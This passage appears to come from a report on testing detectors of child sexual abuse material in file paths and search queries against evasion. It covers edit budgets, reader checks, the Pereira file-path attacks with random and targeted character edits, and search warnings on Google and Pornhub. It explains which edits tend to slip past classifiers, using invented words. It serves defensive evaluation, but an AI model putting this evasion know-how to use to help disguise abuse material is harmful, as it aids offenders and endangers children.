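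A language model can replace words, invent euphemisms and restructure a sentence for a fraction of a cent. This simulates an evader who uses a chatbot. The edits are more varied than misspellings, and a test without them may understate the risk to detectors that rely on particular words. But a general model lacks the private vocabulary of an offender community, and a commercial one may refuse the task or make only weak edits. A path of four words also leaves little to rewrite.

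The main risk is that readers can no longer get the original meaning from the rewritten text. In *Harder to Defend*, a 2026 study of Chinese toxic text, three annotators rated rewrites for harmfulness and naturalness, which is a useful check. The starting instruction in *EvoHarmBench* (2026), which later refines rewrites with feedback, sets a weaker condition that a person who has already seen the original should easily understand the connection. But someone who receives a file has not seen its original name. The link is obvious to a person who knows that "garden chairs" stands for "zorbex", while a stranger will expect garden chairs. Counting such a rewrite as a successful evasion overstates the danger unless the intended readers know the code.

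### What an edit budget measures

Testers set an edit budget, a limit on how far an edited text may differ from the original. They usually measure the difference by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "zorbex" and "zordex" are one apart. With a budget of b, the simulated evader may use any text within distance b of the original. Other budgets limit the number of altered words or the share of altered characters. A program can check these limits quickly, and testers can compare detectors by plotting recall against the budget.

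But a small edit distance does not guarantee that a reader can still understand the text. Changing "beach" to "peach" takes one edit and produces a different word. Limits set as a share of the whole text are especially loose, because the evader can make all the edits in one place. In a 60-character path whose only informative word is "zorbex", a 10% limit allows six changes, enough to replace that word with six unrelated letters.

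A text can be a large distance from the original and still be readable. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) asked six people to write out the original sentences from versions in which a program had replaced characters with look-alikes. Even when the program replaced about 80% of characters, the readers recovered at least 93% of the text on average. A 10% budget would have excluded nearly all of those sentences.

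In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) used the number of replaced letters, and how much each replacement differed from the original letter, to predict whether people could read an altered word. The prediction matched the researchers' judgement only 57% of the time. Models they trained on readers' answers, which took the altered word itself as input, did much better. A tester with too many texts for human readers could use such a model to sort them first, but would need to check how well it works on file names.

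Counting altered words has a similar flaw, because some replacements are much harder to understand than others. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, disguised 20 false claims about COVID-19 in seven ways, altering up to about half the words. They asked language models both to identify the misinformation and to restore the altered words. GPT-4o-mini missed half the claims at about 2.7 code words per sentence, but it usually failed to restore the original after just one code word. With unfamiliar misspellings, it restored most of the words at every level of alteration and still flagged over 80% of the most heavily altered claims.

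Code words hid the meaning from an uninformed reader before they hid it from the detector. Fillies and colleagues used models as readers, and people may do better or worse. They also argue that people with shared knowledge can understand much heavier obfuscation. This matters for offender forums, where members can learn a code from one another. Testers should therefore report results separately for each class of edit, and set the edit budget per word when the aim is to imitate a readable misspelling.

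### Checking that a reader still understands

Human readers are the most direct check on whether an edited text still tells its intended reader what the original did (intent preservation). They should see only the edited text, because someone who also sees the original will recognise "zordex" as "zorbex" even if no stranger could. Seth and colleagues hid the original word for this reason, but their readers saw two altered versions side by side and could combine the clues. The workers who checked NoisyHate saw the clean comment next to the altered one, so their approval is weaker evidence that a stranger would understand the altered version.

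The same test should include unedited texts, because readers make mistakes with those too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews one at a time, mixing originals with texts altered by nine programs that replace words. Readers correctly labelled 89% of the originals as positive or negative, and 72% of the altered reviews. The edits therefore account for a loss of about 17 percentage points, not the full 28. The loss also varied by program. Readers correctly labelled 88% of the texts from one program but only 55% from two others, which is hardly better than guessing.

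A control group is even more important for specialised vocabulary, because a crowd worker who has never seen an offender term won't understand it in any spelling. Suitable readers would be investigators or hotline analysts who already handle such material. Their success at understanding the original terms sets the standard for the edited ones. These readers are scarce, so a tester may have to check a random sample of each class of edit instead of every text.

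Kurita and colleagues used a different blind design. Ten people rated 200 comments for toxicity, half of them toxic, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The original received the higher rating for 14% of comments, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. That is encouraging, but finding no significant difference in a small sample does not prove that the edits preserved the meaning. It also helps to ask readers directly what the text means, because they can find a comment rude without understanding it, or a file name suspicious without being able to tell what is in the file.

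If readers compare two versions, the wording of the question matters. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning. The researchers recommend asking readers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the changes preserve the meaning, and requiring an average of at least 4. Texts from two well-known word-replacement programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When they tightened one program's limits to match readers' judgements of meaning and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

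*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) puts the share of invalid texts even higher, at 96% to 99% of successful word-replacement attacks. That estimate counts an attack as invalid if any replacement changes the meaning, so attacks that replace many words nearly always count as invalid. Character edits can preserve much more of the meaning. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators identified 99% of altered Chinese characters shown without context, though unrecognisable forms had already been removed from the study's catalogue.

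Grammar and naturalness matter less for shared files. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally copied PDF, whose readers know it has been altered and don't care as long as they can understand it. The same is largely true of people who download a file with an odd name. ANTHRO's advantage in naturalness would matter more on a platform where human moderators might notice strange spelling.

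Several readers should judge each text, and the tester should report how far they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are the same. Suppose two readers each call 90 of 100 texts readable, and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

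Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Guo and colleagues reported 0.815 for whether posts were offensive, using a version of kappa for three readers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators reached only 0.33 on the labels before resolving their differences. When people disagree this much about what counts as harmful, some of a detector's apparent errors are cases where the label itself is disputed. Comparing each model's classifications of the original and edited versions of the same post, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

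After this check, the tester discards texts whose meaning readers could not recover. Suppose a detector flags 100 illegal file names, and a program then edits every one of them:

| | Readable | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still flagged | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Missed | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Counting every miss as an evasion gives a success rate of 60%, but this includes names that are no longer readable. The detector misses 35 of the 70 readable names, so its miss rate on readable disguises is 50%. The editing program's success rate is 35%, because only 35 of its 100 attempts produced a name that was both readable and undetected. A report should give both of these rates and label each one.

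Unreadable names are more common among the misses because an edit that removes the evidence the detector uses often removes the meaning too. To save money, a tester might ask readers to check only the misses. That would give an evasion rate of 47% (35 of 75 names), which is slightly too low because the five unreadable names that the detector flagged still count as detections. Readers therefore need to check a sample of the flagged names as well.

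Discarding texts also changes the mix of edits. The workers on NoisyHate rejected more than 30% of the comments with abbreviations or special characters, but only about 11% of those whose capital letters spelled a second word. An overall result computed after such filtering gives more weight to the types of edit that readers accept more readily. This filtering does not apply to private collectors' files, which the tester counts separately.

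### Editing harmless texts as well

A detector can catch disguised words by treating any odd spelling as suspicious. It would have excellent recall on edited illegal texts, but it would also flag children's misspellings, foreign names and playful usernames. Testing on NoisyHate would not expose this problem because all its comments are toxic, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%.

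To check whether a detector responds only to strange spelling, testers can make the same edits to harmless texts and measure the false positive rate before and after. If it does, its scores will rise for both the illegal and the harmless texts. Lee and colleagues started with pairs of toxic and neutral sentences on the same subject and applied the same rules to both. For file paths, a tester could match each illegal path with a harmless one of similar length and structure, then alter a word in the same position in each.

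In the tests by Wang and colleagues, edits raised the false alarm rate by 4.7 percentage points among posts that were harmless or too ambiguous to judge. If the same increase held for file names, a storage service with 2,000 harmless files that had similarly unusual spellings would get about 94 extra false alarms. If the service held only ten illegal files, those extra alarms would outnumber the detector's correct detections.

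## The file-path experiment, step by step

Pereira and colleagues edited file paths from real criminal investigations and measured how many a detector still flagged, whereas most tests in the previous section used comments, reviews and social media posts. They released the study in 2020, revised it in 2021 and later published a journal version. Their best detector lost little recall in either of two simulated attacks. But both attacks were weaker than those of someone deliberately trying to evade detection would be, and they measured the detector's low false positive rate at a stricter threshold than the one they used for recall.

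### The paths and their labels

The paths came from Project VIC, which investigators and technology companies started in 2011 to help police handle seized child abuse material. The dataset has 1,010,000 paths from 55,312 storage systems, such as computers and external drives. Each path has one of four labels for what the file contained. *Project VIC*, a Police Chief Magazine article that study co-author Richard Brown helped write, describes a standard scheme for sorting seized files by their legality.

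| Label | Paths | Share of positive paths |
|---|---|---|
| Non-pertinent | 717,448 | |
| Child abuse material (CSAM) | 33,901 | 11.6% |
| Child exploitive / age difficult | 250,724 | 85.7% |
| Computer-generated or animated | 7,927 | 2.7% |

The researchers merged the last three labels into one positive class of 292,552 paths and trained the detectors to separate it from the rest. Only about one in nine positive paths has the CSAM label. The name of the largest category suggests that it includes both pictures that exploit a child without being clearly illegal and pictures whose subject might be an adult. A flag that counts as correct in this study could therefore lead an officer to a file that is not illegal.

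Because the paper reports recall only for the merged class, it is also hard to tell how well the detectors find CSAM itself. A detector that flags 94.3% of the positive paths misses about 16,700 of them. Its recall on the CSAM label could be anywhere from 51%, if all the missed paths had that label, to 100%, if none did.

Because one folder name can apply to hundreds of files, a detector could do well just by recognising folders that appeared in both the training and test data. To prevent this, Pereira and colleagues divided the data into ten parts by storage system. They trained each detector on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

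This separation is imperfect because the researchers identified each storage system by the beginning of its file paths. An offender's laptop and external drive could count as two systems, so one could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The detector would then have an advantage it would lack on a stranger's disk. Computers belonging to different people could also count as one system if their paths began the same way.

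Investigators recovered the files by carving, which searches a disk's raw bytes for the patterns that mark where a file begins and ends. Carving can recover a file even when the directory entry that holds its name is missing, so some paths may contain names that forensic software assigned. If such names were more common among the positive paths, a detector could learn to recognise them, and its recall would be lower on a storage service where nobody had carved the files. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

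### Eight detectors on unedited paths

Six of the eight detectors combined a table of features with a standard classifier. The features were either the 5,000 most frequent words or the 50,000 most frequent runs of one to three characters (n-grams). The researchers paired each kind of feature with logistic regression and two other classifiers:

- Naive Bayes compares how common each feature is in positive and harmless paths, then multiplies these ratios as if the features were independent of one another.
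- Boosted decision trees combine many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The other two detectors were neural networks that take in the characters in order. One was the convolutional network (CNN) described in the first section. The other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a path one character at a time and updates a running summary.

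The table gives averages over the ten test parts. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive path gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last column is the standard deviation of recall, which measures how much recall varied between the parts.

| Features | Classifier | AUC | Precision | Recall | Spread of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Logistic regression | 0.967 | 0.904 | 0.787 | 0.202 |
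| Words | Naive Bayes | 0.972 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.114 |
| Words | Boosted trees | 0.982 | 0.903 | 0.827 | 0.203 |
| N-grams | Logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.793 | 0.202 |
| N-grams | Naive Bayes | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.913 | 0.085 |
| N-grams | Boosted trees | 0.983 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.203 |
| Characters | CNN | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.060 |
| Characters | LSTM | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.213 |

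The CNN did best on every measure. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 2.5% of the harmless paths. Naive Bayes with n-grams had the second-highest recall, but by the same calculation it flagged about 7% of the harmless paths. A police force scanning mostly harmless files would have almost three times as many false alarms to check with Naive Bayes as with the CNN.

The spread matters because an operator will use the detector on one disk at a time. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.787 with a standard deviation of 0.202 means that at least one test part had a recall of about 0.6 or lower. Five of the eight detectors varied about this much. The CNN varied much less, though by the same reasoning at least one of its ten results was below 0.9.

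Such large variation is surprising because each part contained about 5,500 storage systems, so differences between individual owners should have averaged out. A few systems, or groups of computers that the researchers could not tell apart, probably supplied a large share of the positive paths. If so, the averages mainly describe how well each detector handled those few collections, and the million paths give much less evidence about new offenders than a sample of that size normally would.

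### Changing characters at random

In the first attack, a program picked a random position in a positive path and put a random letter or digit there. It repeated this until it had used up an edit budget of 10, 15 or 20% of the path's length. It had no information about the detector. The invented path /disk2/velmo/trask/zorbex_04.jpg has 32 characters, so a 10% budget allows three changes. One possible result is:

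/disk2Qvelmo/tr7sk/zorbex_0k.jpg

The program altered "trask", changed a digit in the file number and replaced the slash between two folders, but left "zorbex" intact. Someone trying to hide this file would have started with "zorbex" and had no reason to touch the slash.

Pereira and colleagues considered 10 to 15% a reasonable share of characters to alter if names were to stay understandable to the people offenders share files with. They based this range on earlier work on altering ordinary text, and added 20% as a stress test. They report no check with human readers. At 15%, most paths would have 6 to 30 altered characters, and whether anyone could still understand the name would depend on where those characters were.

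The CNN's recall fell by 0.07 with 15% of characters changed and by about 0.1 with 20%. It would still flag about 87 of 100 positive paths at 15% and about 84 at 20%. Word-based Naive Bayes lost 0.02 and about 0.05 at the same two levels. Boosted trees lost the most, possibly because they had overfitted the training data, according to the researchers.

They also measured how far each path's score fell. The table gives the average fall, with a negative number where the score rose.

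| Detector | 10% changed | 15% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Words, naive Bayes | about 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Words, boosted trees | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| N-grams, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| N-grams, naive Bayes | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| N-grams, boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CNN | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| LSTM | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

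These averages can understate the attack's effect on some files. Changing 15% of characters lowered the CNN's scores by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If 94% of paths kept their original score and 6% lost 0.8, the average fall would be 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.19, close to the published figures. The study does not give the full distribution, but a small average fall is compatible with a few files going from almost certain detection to almost certain escape.

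### Why noise helped one detector

Naive Bayes with n-grams flagged more of the positive paths after the random changes than before. Pereira and colleagues explain that a change can raise a score as well as lower it. The way naive Bayes combines evidence probably explains why the rises outweighed the falls.

Each n-gram in a path counts for or against flagging it. The detector adds these contributions on a logarithmic scale and flags the path if the total is above zero. For example, a path that should be flagged might get +4 from suspicious n-grams and −5 from n-grams that are common in harmless paths. Its total is −1, so the detector misses it. If random changes happen to destroy harmless-looking n-grams worth −2, the total rises to +1 and the detector flags the path.

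The same noise might not hide many paths that the detector already flags. Naive Bayes treats overlapping fragments such as "zor", "orb" and "rbe" as separate evidence, even though they come from one word, so its totals tend to be extreme. A path with a total of +30 can lose 5 and still be far above zero. Recall rises if the noise pushes more missed paths above zero than flagged paths below it. For example, if the detector flags 913 of 1,000 positive paths, and noise hides 10 of those but exposes 20 of the other 87, recall rises from 0.913 to 0.923.

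This detector's apparent resistance to noise is not a good reason for a buyer to choose it. The researchers edited only positive paths, so they could not tell whether the same changes would raise the scores of harmless ones. If random-looking characters tend to raise the score, harmless files with automatically generated names could cause many false alarms, and this detector already had the lowest precision of the eight.

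### Why random changes understate a purposeful evader

Suppose a path has 100 characters, six of which spell the telling word "zorbex", and the program changes 15 different characters. The chance that all of them fall outside the word is

(85/100) × (84/99) × (83/98) × (82/97) × (81/96) × (80/95) ≈ 0.37

The word therefore survives unchanged about 37% of the time. It survives 52% of the time with a budget of 10%, and 25% with a budget of 20%. An evader who knows that "zorbex" is the problem can alter it every time by changing only one character.

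The difference between random and deliberate changes is larger when a path contains several words that suggest illegal material. With two six-letter words and 15 random character changes, at least one word stays intact about 61% of the time. An evader who chooses which characters to change could alter both words with two changes. A detector that flags any path containing either word intact would therefore have a recall of about 61% against the random attack and zero against the deliberate one.

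The CNN does not work like this imaginary detector. In a 100-character path, 15 random changes damage any given six-letter word 63% of the time, but the network lost only 7 percentage points of recall. It must usually be combining several clues or recognising damaged words from their remaining letters. This is evidence that it resists noise, but weaker evidence that it resists deliberate evasion, because a person could remove some of the clues that random changes leave in place.

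### Changing the telling words

The second attack tried to simulate a better-informed evader. Pereira and colleagues gave the program a list of words associated with positive paths, compiled from the training data. They argued that because the data came from offenders' own disks, other offenders would have similar files and know the vocabulary. This assumption is reasonable and even generous to the evader, since few offenders could calculate how strongly each word is associated with illegal files across tens of thousands of disks.

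They ranked words by their odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If "zorbex" occurs in 90 of 1,000 positive paths and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, its odds are 90/910 and 10/990, so its odds ratio is about 9.8. The list contained every word with a ratio above 2.

For each path, the program found the listed word with the highest ratio and replaced one of its characters, chosen at random, with a random letter or digit. It then went on to the next-highest word, up to a limit of one, two, three or four words. With a limit of two, it might turn the invented path into this:

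/disk2/v3lmo/trask/zorbQx_04.jpg

Recall changed little for every detector. Logistic regression and boosted trees lost more than naive Bayes and the neural networks, and most of the loss came from the first altered word. Even with four altered words, no detector's average score fell by more than 0.03, and the CNN's average fall was about zero. The researchers concluded that an attacker who can't see the detector's output will find it hard to disguise a path while keeping it close to the original, even with a list of telling words.

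That conclusion may be right, but the experiment does not fairly compare aimed and random changes because the budgets were so different. In a 100-character path, the random attack could change 15 characters and the aimed attack at most four. A fairer test would compare four changes of each kind, and the published figures allow a rough version of it. At a budget of 10%, ten random changes in such a path lowered the CNN's score by 0.03, so four might lower it by about 0.012. Four aimed changes lowered it by about zero.

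Targeting specific words therefore doesn't seem to have helped the evader against the CNN, which is surprising if the list identified the words that mattered. The network may rely on patterns across the whole path and depend little on any single word, or the program may have often changed the wrong words.

The second explanation is plausible because odds ratios favour rare words. Suppose the invented word "grelk" occurs in two positive paths and no harmless ones. Its odds ratio is infinite, so it ranks above "zorbex". But a word that rare is unlikely to be among the 5,000 most frequent, so a word-based detector would ignore it and changing it would have no effect. The paper mentions no minimum count to exclude such words.

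Some paths may also have contained no listed word, and the program would have left those unchanged. Al-Nabki and colleagues noticed that paths in their Spanish police data tended to lack explicit words. If a third of the positive paths had nothing to edit, an attack that hid 6% of the paths it edited would lower recall by only 4 percentage points. To interpret the result, readers need to know how many paths the program changed and how many words in each.

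Here too, some scores fell much further than the average. Pereira and colleagues mention examples in which a single change caused a "drastic drop" in the score, but do not say how many there were. For the CNN with four altered words, the standard deviation of the drop was 0.04. If one path in 400 lost 0.8 and the others lost nothing, the standard deviation would be 0.04 and the average would round to zero. Such rare failures are of little use to an evader who makes one blind attempt, but much more useful to one who can find out which changes worked.

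### What the simulated evader could not do

Neither simulated evader ever learned whether an attempt had worked. The revised paper nevertheless describes the setting as hard-label black-box, which usually means that an attacker can submit inputs to a detector and see its final decisions but not its scores, as in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020). The malware attack in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise needs a verdict of malicious or benign for any file the attacker submits. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses "hard black-box" for an attacker who gets no verdicts and has only one attempt, which is closer to the file-path experiment.

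Someone comparing products who takes "hard-label" in its usual sense would think the CNN had withstood an evader who could keep trying, but the experiment didn't test that. A figure caption in the first version of the paper is also misleading. It describes the word-list attack as white-box, although the evader had only a vocabulary and not the detector's weights.

The results therefore apply more directly to police software for seized disks than to a detector on an online service, although the paper proposes the method for both. The owner of a seized disk doesn't get the software's verdicts in time to act on them.

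The simulated evaders also had to keep most of the original file name. They could change one character in a telling word, but they could not replace the word with a code word or rename the file entirely. This restriction fits peer-to-peer networks, but it excludes private collectors and sharers who describe the material elsewhere, since neither needs informative file names.

Replacing every owner-chosen name in a path would remove far more evidence than either attack. If the owner of the invented path renamed both folders and the file, "velmo", "trask" and "zorbex" would all disappear, and a detector could use only clues such as file type, numbering or folder structure. The CNN might have learned something from these, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. A tester could test this by replacing all such names in a sample of positive paths with ordinary ones and reporting recall on those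 paths separately.

The first version of the paper concluded that the models were "robust to some adversarial attacks". In the abstract of the journal version, Pereira and colleagues, including co-author Hyrum Anderson, claim "stable behavior under adversarial attacks previously used in natural language tasks". This wording is more precise because it identifies where the attacks came from. Researchers had used random character changes to test how well language software handles noisy text, and these changes do not imitate what offenders do to file names. The results support the claim that the CNN withstands small, random changes to otherwise informative names.

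### A low false positive rate at a different threshold

The revised study added tests on harmless paths from outside the Project VIC data. These tests matter because a storage company would scan mostly ordinary customers' files. They produced the false positive rates on Windows paths given in the first section, which were 3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.5% at a threshold of 0.85. The journal abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.2% on paths from Common Crawl, a public archive of web data.

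The recall of 0.943 on unedited paths fits the ordinary threshold of 0.5, as do the losses of recall under attack. The researchers reported no measured recall for thresholds above 0.8, so readers cannot treat that recall and the 0.5% false positive rate as the performance of one detector at one threshold.

The table applies the rates for Windows paths to a hypothetical scan of a million files, 100 of them illegal, and assumes that recall on those 100 matches the study's average. A scan of that size is realistic, since Police Chief Magazine describes single seizures with hundreds of thousands or even millions of images and videos.

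| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 30,000 | about 5,000 |
| Illegal files flagged, names unedited | 94 | unknown, at most 94 |
| Illegal files flagged, 15% of characters changed at random | 87 | unknown, at most 87 |

The figures in the right-hand column are upper limits because raising a threshold cannot make a detector flag more files. At a threshold of 0.5, reviewers would open about 320 flagged files for each illegal one they found, even with no evasion. At 0.85, they would open at least 54. If the stricter threshold cut the number of illegal files flagged from 94 to 50, reviewers would open about 100 for each one they found, and the detector would miss half the illegal files.

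Recall under attack could also fall further at the stricter threshold of 0.85 than at 0.5. Random changes lowered the CNN's scores by an average of 0.05, which could cause it to miss many illegal paths if their original scores are just above 0.85.

Pereira and colleagues could fill this gap without running a new attack if they kept the scores. Each edited path already has a score, so counting how many are above 0.85 would give recall under attack at the stricter threshold. If they repeated the count at every threshold and reported each result with the false positive rate on harmless paths, an operator could see how many illegal files the detector would miss under attack while keeping false alarms to a tolerable number.

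## Testing detectors of search terms

A search query may have only two or three words and no folder names to add context, so changing one word can remove most of the evidence. But a query also has to retrieve something, which limits how far a searcher can change it. Search logs record what people type after a warning or a block, so a tester can study real rewordings instead of simulating them. The results can be misleading, however, if the tester uses the detector itself to decide which later queries still seek CSAM.

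### An altered query has to find something

Because Google's system looks for a sexual element and a reference to a minor together, an evader has to hide only one of them. If such a detector recognises each element in 80% of altered queries, and does so independently, it flags 64% of those queries (0.8 × 0.8). Flagging on one element alone would not help, because the detector would then warn people searching for legal pornography or children's clothes.

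An altered query succeeds only if the detector misses it and the search system still understands it, so a test has to score both. Testers cannot check the second condition by searching for real CSAM. They can instead build a closed index of harmless documents in which invented words stand in for the banned ones, and then run the test in four steps:

1. Run each original query and count the relevant documents among the first ten results.
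2. Alter the query in a way that fits the threat model.
3. Record whether the detector flags the altered query.
4. Run the altered query and count the relevant documents again.

The tester divides the number of relevant documents the altered query returns by the number the original returns to get the share of useful results the searcher keeps. If "zorbex velmo" returns eight relevant documents and "zordex velmo" returns six, the searcher keeps 75%. The tester sets a minimum share in advance, say 50%, and counts an evasion only when the detector misses the altered query and the searcher keeps at least that share.

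The table gives hypothetical results for 100 altered queries, with the same detector used on two search systems. One matches words exactly and the other corrects spelling.

| Result | Exact matching | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, search still works | 5 | 55 |
| Missed, search fails | 75 | 25 |
| Flagged, search still works | 5 | 15 |
| Flagged, search fails | 15 | 5 |

The detector flags 20 of the 100 queries on each system, so a test that measured only the flag rate would show no difference between them. But five queries work without being flagged under exact matching, compared with 55 under spelling correction. Among the queries that still work, recall is 50% with exact matching (five of ten) and 21% with spelling correction (15 of 70).

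The tester should also record which version of the query the detector checks. A system that corrects "zordex" to "zorbex" before searching could give the corrected version to the detector as well. If the detector checks only what the person typed, it may miss the misspelled term, and the system will then search for "zorbex" anyway.

A closed index can show how a search system handles misspellings, but not whether offenders are using a new code word for real material. Only the search company can safely test for this. Its engineers could compare the identifiers of the documents returned for the old and new words, without anyone opening the documents.

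### When the detector also measures the result

Search services show warnings to discourage people from continuing. The simplest way to judge a warning is to count the sessions in which the detector flags no further query. (A session is a period of activity that the service attributes to one browser or user.) This count has a flaw, which an example with 100 warned sessions makes clear:

| What the person does after the warning | Sessions | What the detector records |
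|---|---|---|
| Searches again in words it recognises | 20 | A repeat |
| Searches again in words it does not recognise | 10 | No repeat |
| Stops searching for CSAM | 70 | No repeat |

Measured desistance is 80%, but only 70% of the people stopped. The ten who successfully evaded the detector count as successes for the warning.

The same warning would appear more effective if the detector missed more repeats. If the word list went out of date and the detector recognised only ten of the 20 repeats, measured desistance would rise to 90% although nobody had changed their behaviour. A service should therefore check that the detector's recall has stayed the same before treating a rise in this figure as an improvement.

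False positives also inflate the desistance rate. If 30 of the 70 people who stopped were following a news story and had never wanted CSAM, the warning was relevant only to the other 70 people who saw it. Of those, 40 stopped, so the true desistance rate was 57%.

### The new warning on Google Search

Google was showing its warning about 20 million times a month when it replaced the message in several countries in February 2025. The old message focused on how to report CSAM, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and offered confidential help. Umbach and colleagues measured whether people who saw the new message were less likely to search for CSAM again in the same session.

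The sample consisted of sessions from 17 January to 20 May 2025 that contained at least one query the system had classified as CSAM-seeking. The main analysis compared 696,653 sessions in nine countries that received the new warning, including the United States, Germany and Australia, with 371,673 sessions in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. People in those five countries saw no warning before or after the change, although Google filtered their results.

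The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in the countries with the new warning. For example, if the share of sessions with a repeat query falls from 30% to 25% where the warning changed and from 30% to 29% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of four percentage points.

The estimated fall was 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0. When the researchers used only European countries, the fall was 5.6 points. Both figures compare the new warning with the old one, so they do not measure the effect of having a warning rather than none.

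The comparison countries correct for some of the detector's errors. If Google had updated its classifier everywhere in March and the update had affected both groups equally, the subtraction would have removed the effect. The subtraction also removes a constant level of rewording, so if ten sessions in every 100 switch to unrecognised words both before and after the change, the measured fall is still right.

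The subtraction cannot remove rewording caused by the new warning, because nobody in the comparison countries saw that warning. The next table shows how different changes in behaviour could produce the same measured fall of four points, assuming nothing changed in the comparison countries.

| Per 100 sessions | Repeat in recognised words | Switch to unrecognised words | Total who continue |
|---|---|---|---|
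| Old warning | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| New warning, more switching | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| New warning, same switching | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| New warning, less switching | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The true fall could be zero, four or six points. The published result would disappear entirely if the new warning had made about four more people in every 100 switch to unrecognised words than the old one did. It's not obvious which way the error would go, because a message about consequences might make people more careful with their wording, but an offer of confidential help might make them less inclined to carry on.

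Rewording between sessions could also distort the result. The sample includes only sessions with at least one recognised query, so someone who learns to begin with unrecognised words drops out of it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sessions come from habitual searchers, 60% of whom repeat, and 800 from other people, 10% of whom repeat. The overall repeat rate is 20%. If half of the habitual searchers' sessions drop out, the rate falls to 15.6% (140 repeats in 900 sessions), although nobody has stopped searching. The rate would also fall if habitual searchers moved to another service.

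Umbach and colleagues say that a person who gives up looks the same in Google's logs as one who closes the page and opens the Tor browser. They also acknowledge that the classifiers miss some queries, but treat this as a limit on who sees the warning. They do not discuss whether a warned person might keep searching with terms the classifiers miss and so be counted as deterred.

The researchers found signs that false positives had affected the measure. In late March 2025, police arrested a former Danish politician in a CSAM case, and related searches surged in Denmark. People following the story tended to make one flagged query and stop. The researchers think this lowered the repeat rate in the comparison countries, making the new warning look less effective that week.

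The study's evidence on help-seeking does not depend on counting missing searches. In the nine countries, people clicked a link to a help service in 0.73% of sessions. In the United Kingdom, where the old warning already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Visits to helpline websites also rose in all five countries the researchers analysed. So some people responded to the message, but far too few clicked to account for a fall of 3.8 points.

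### The Pornhub chatbot

A British trial on the pornography site Pornhub produced a much larger figure. From March 2022, anyone in the UK who searched for a banned term saw a warning page and a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, reports that in 82% of sessions with a warning, one warning was enough to stop such searches for the rest of the session. The University of Tasmania's evaluators measured this by counting sessions in which no later search triggered the warning.

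The Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024) describes the result as 82% of "users" who "did not appear to search again" for such images. The figure actually counts sessions, not people, and covers only searches that used banned terms. Pornhub's list has more than 28,000 terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, but a person can still search with a term that is not on it. If people did so in ten of every 100 sessions, and those ten were counted in the 82%, the true share of sessions in which people stopped searching would be 72%.

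People may be more tempted to reword a banned search on Pornhub than on Google, because Pornhub returns no results while Google still returns a filtered page. Smith comes close to this problem in noting that a warning is "only as good as the keyword list that triggers it", and also says that some people may have moved to other sites, but does not adjust the 82% for rewording or for moves to other sites.

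Some of the trial's evidence suggests that rewording was not widespread. After a warning, people generally made fewer searches of any kind, including legal ones, though many stayed on the site and watched videos. Someone who kept trying new words would make more searches. But a minority could have reworded their searches without changing the general pattern, and people can also look for material by browsing categories or following links between videos.

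The evaluators could have checked directly for rewording, because Pornhub's owner gave them the exact text of every search in one year of warned sessions, along with the titles of the videos viewed. Experts could have read the later searches in a random sample of the sessions where users appeared to stop searching for illegal material.

The 82% also depends on how the site defined a session. It identified sessions by cookies, small files that a browser stores, so a session could last from a few minutes to several weeks. A person who opened three private browser windows and made one banned search in each would be recorded as three sessions that stopped after one warning.

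The 82% figure has no comparison group either, because the evaluators had no data from before the site introduced its first warning in February 2021. They could not tell how many people would have made only one banned search anyway. If that share was 75%, the warning would account for only seven percentage points. The list of banned terms also flags searches by people who are looking for something else. Smith describes a helpline caller who said he had searched only for legal adult pornography and suspected that a phrase about lack of consent had triggered the warning.

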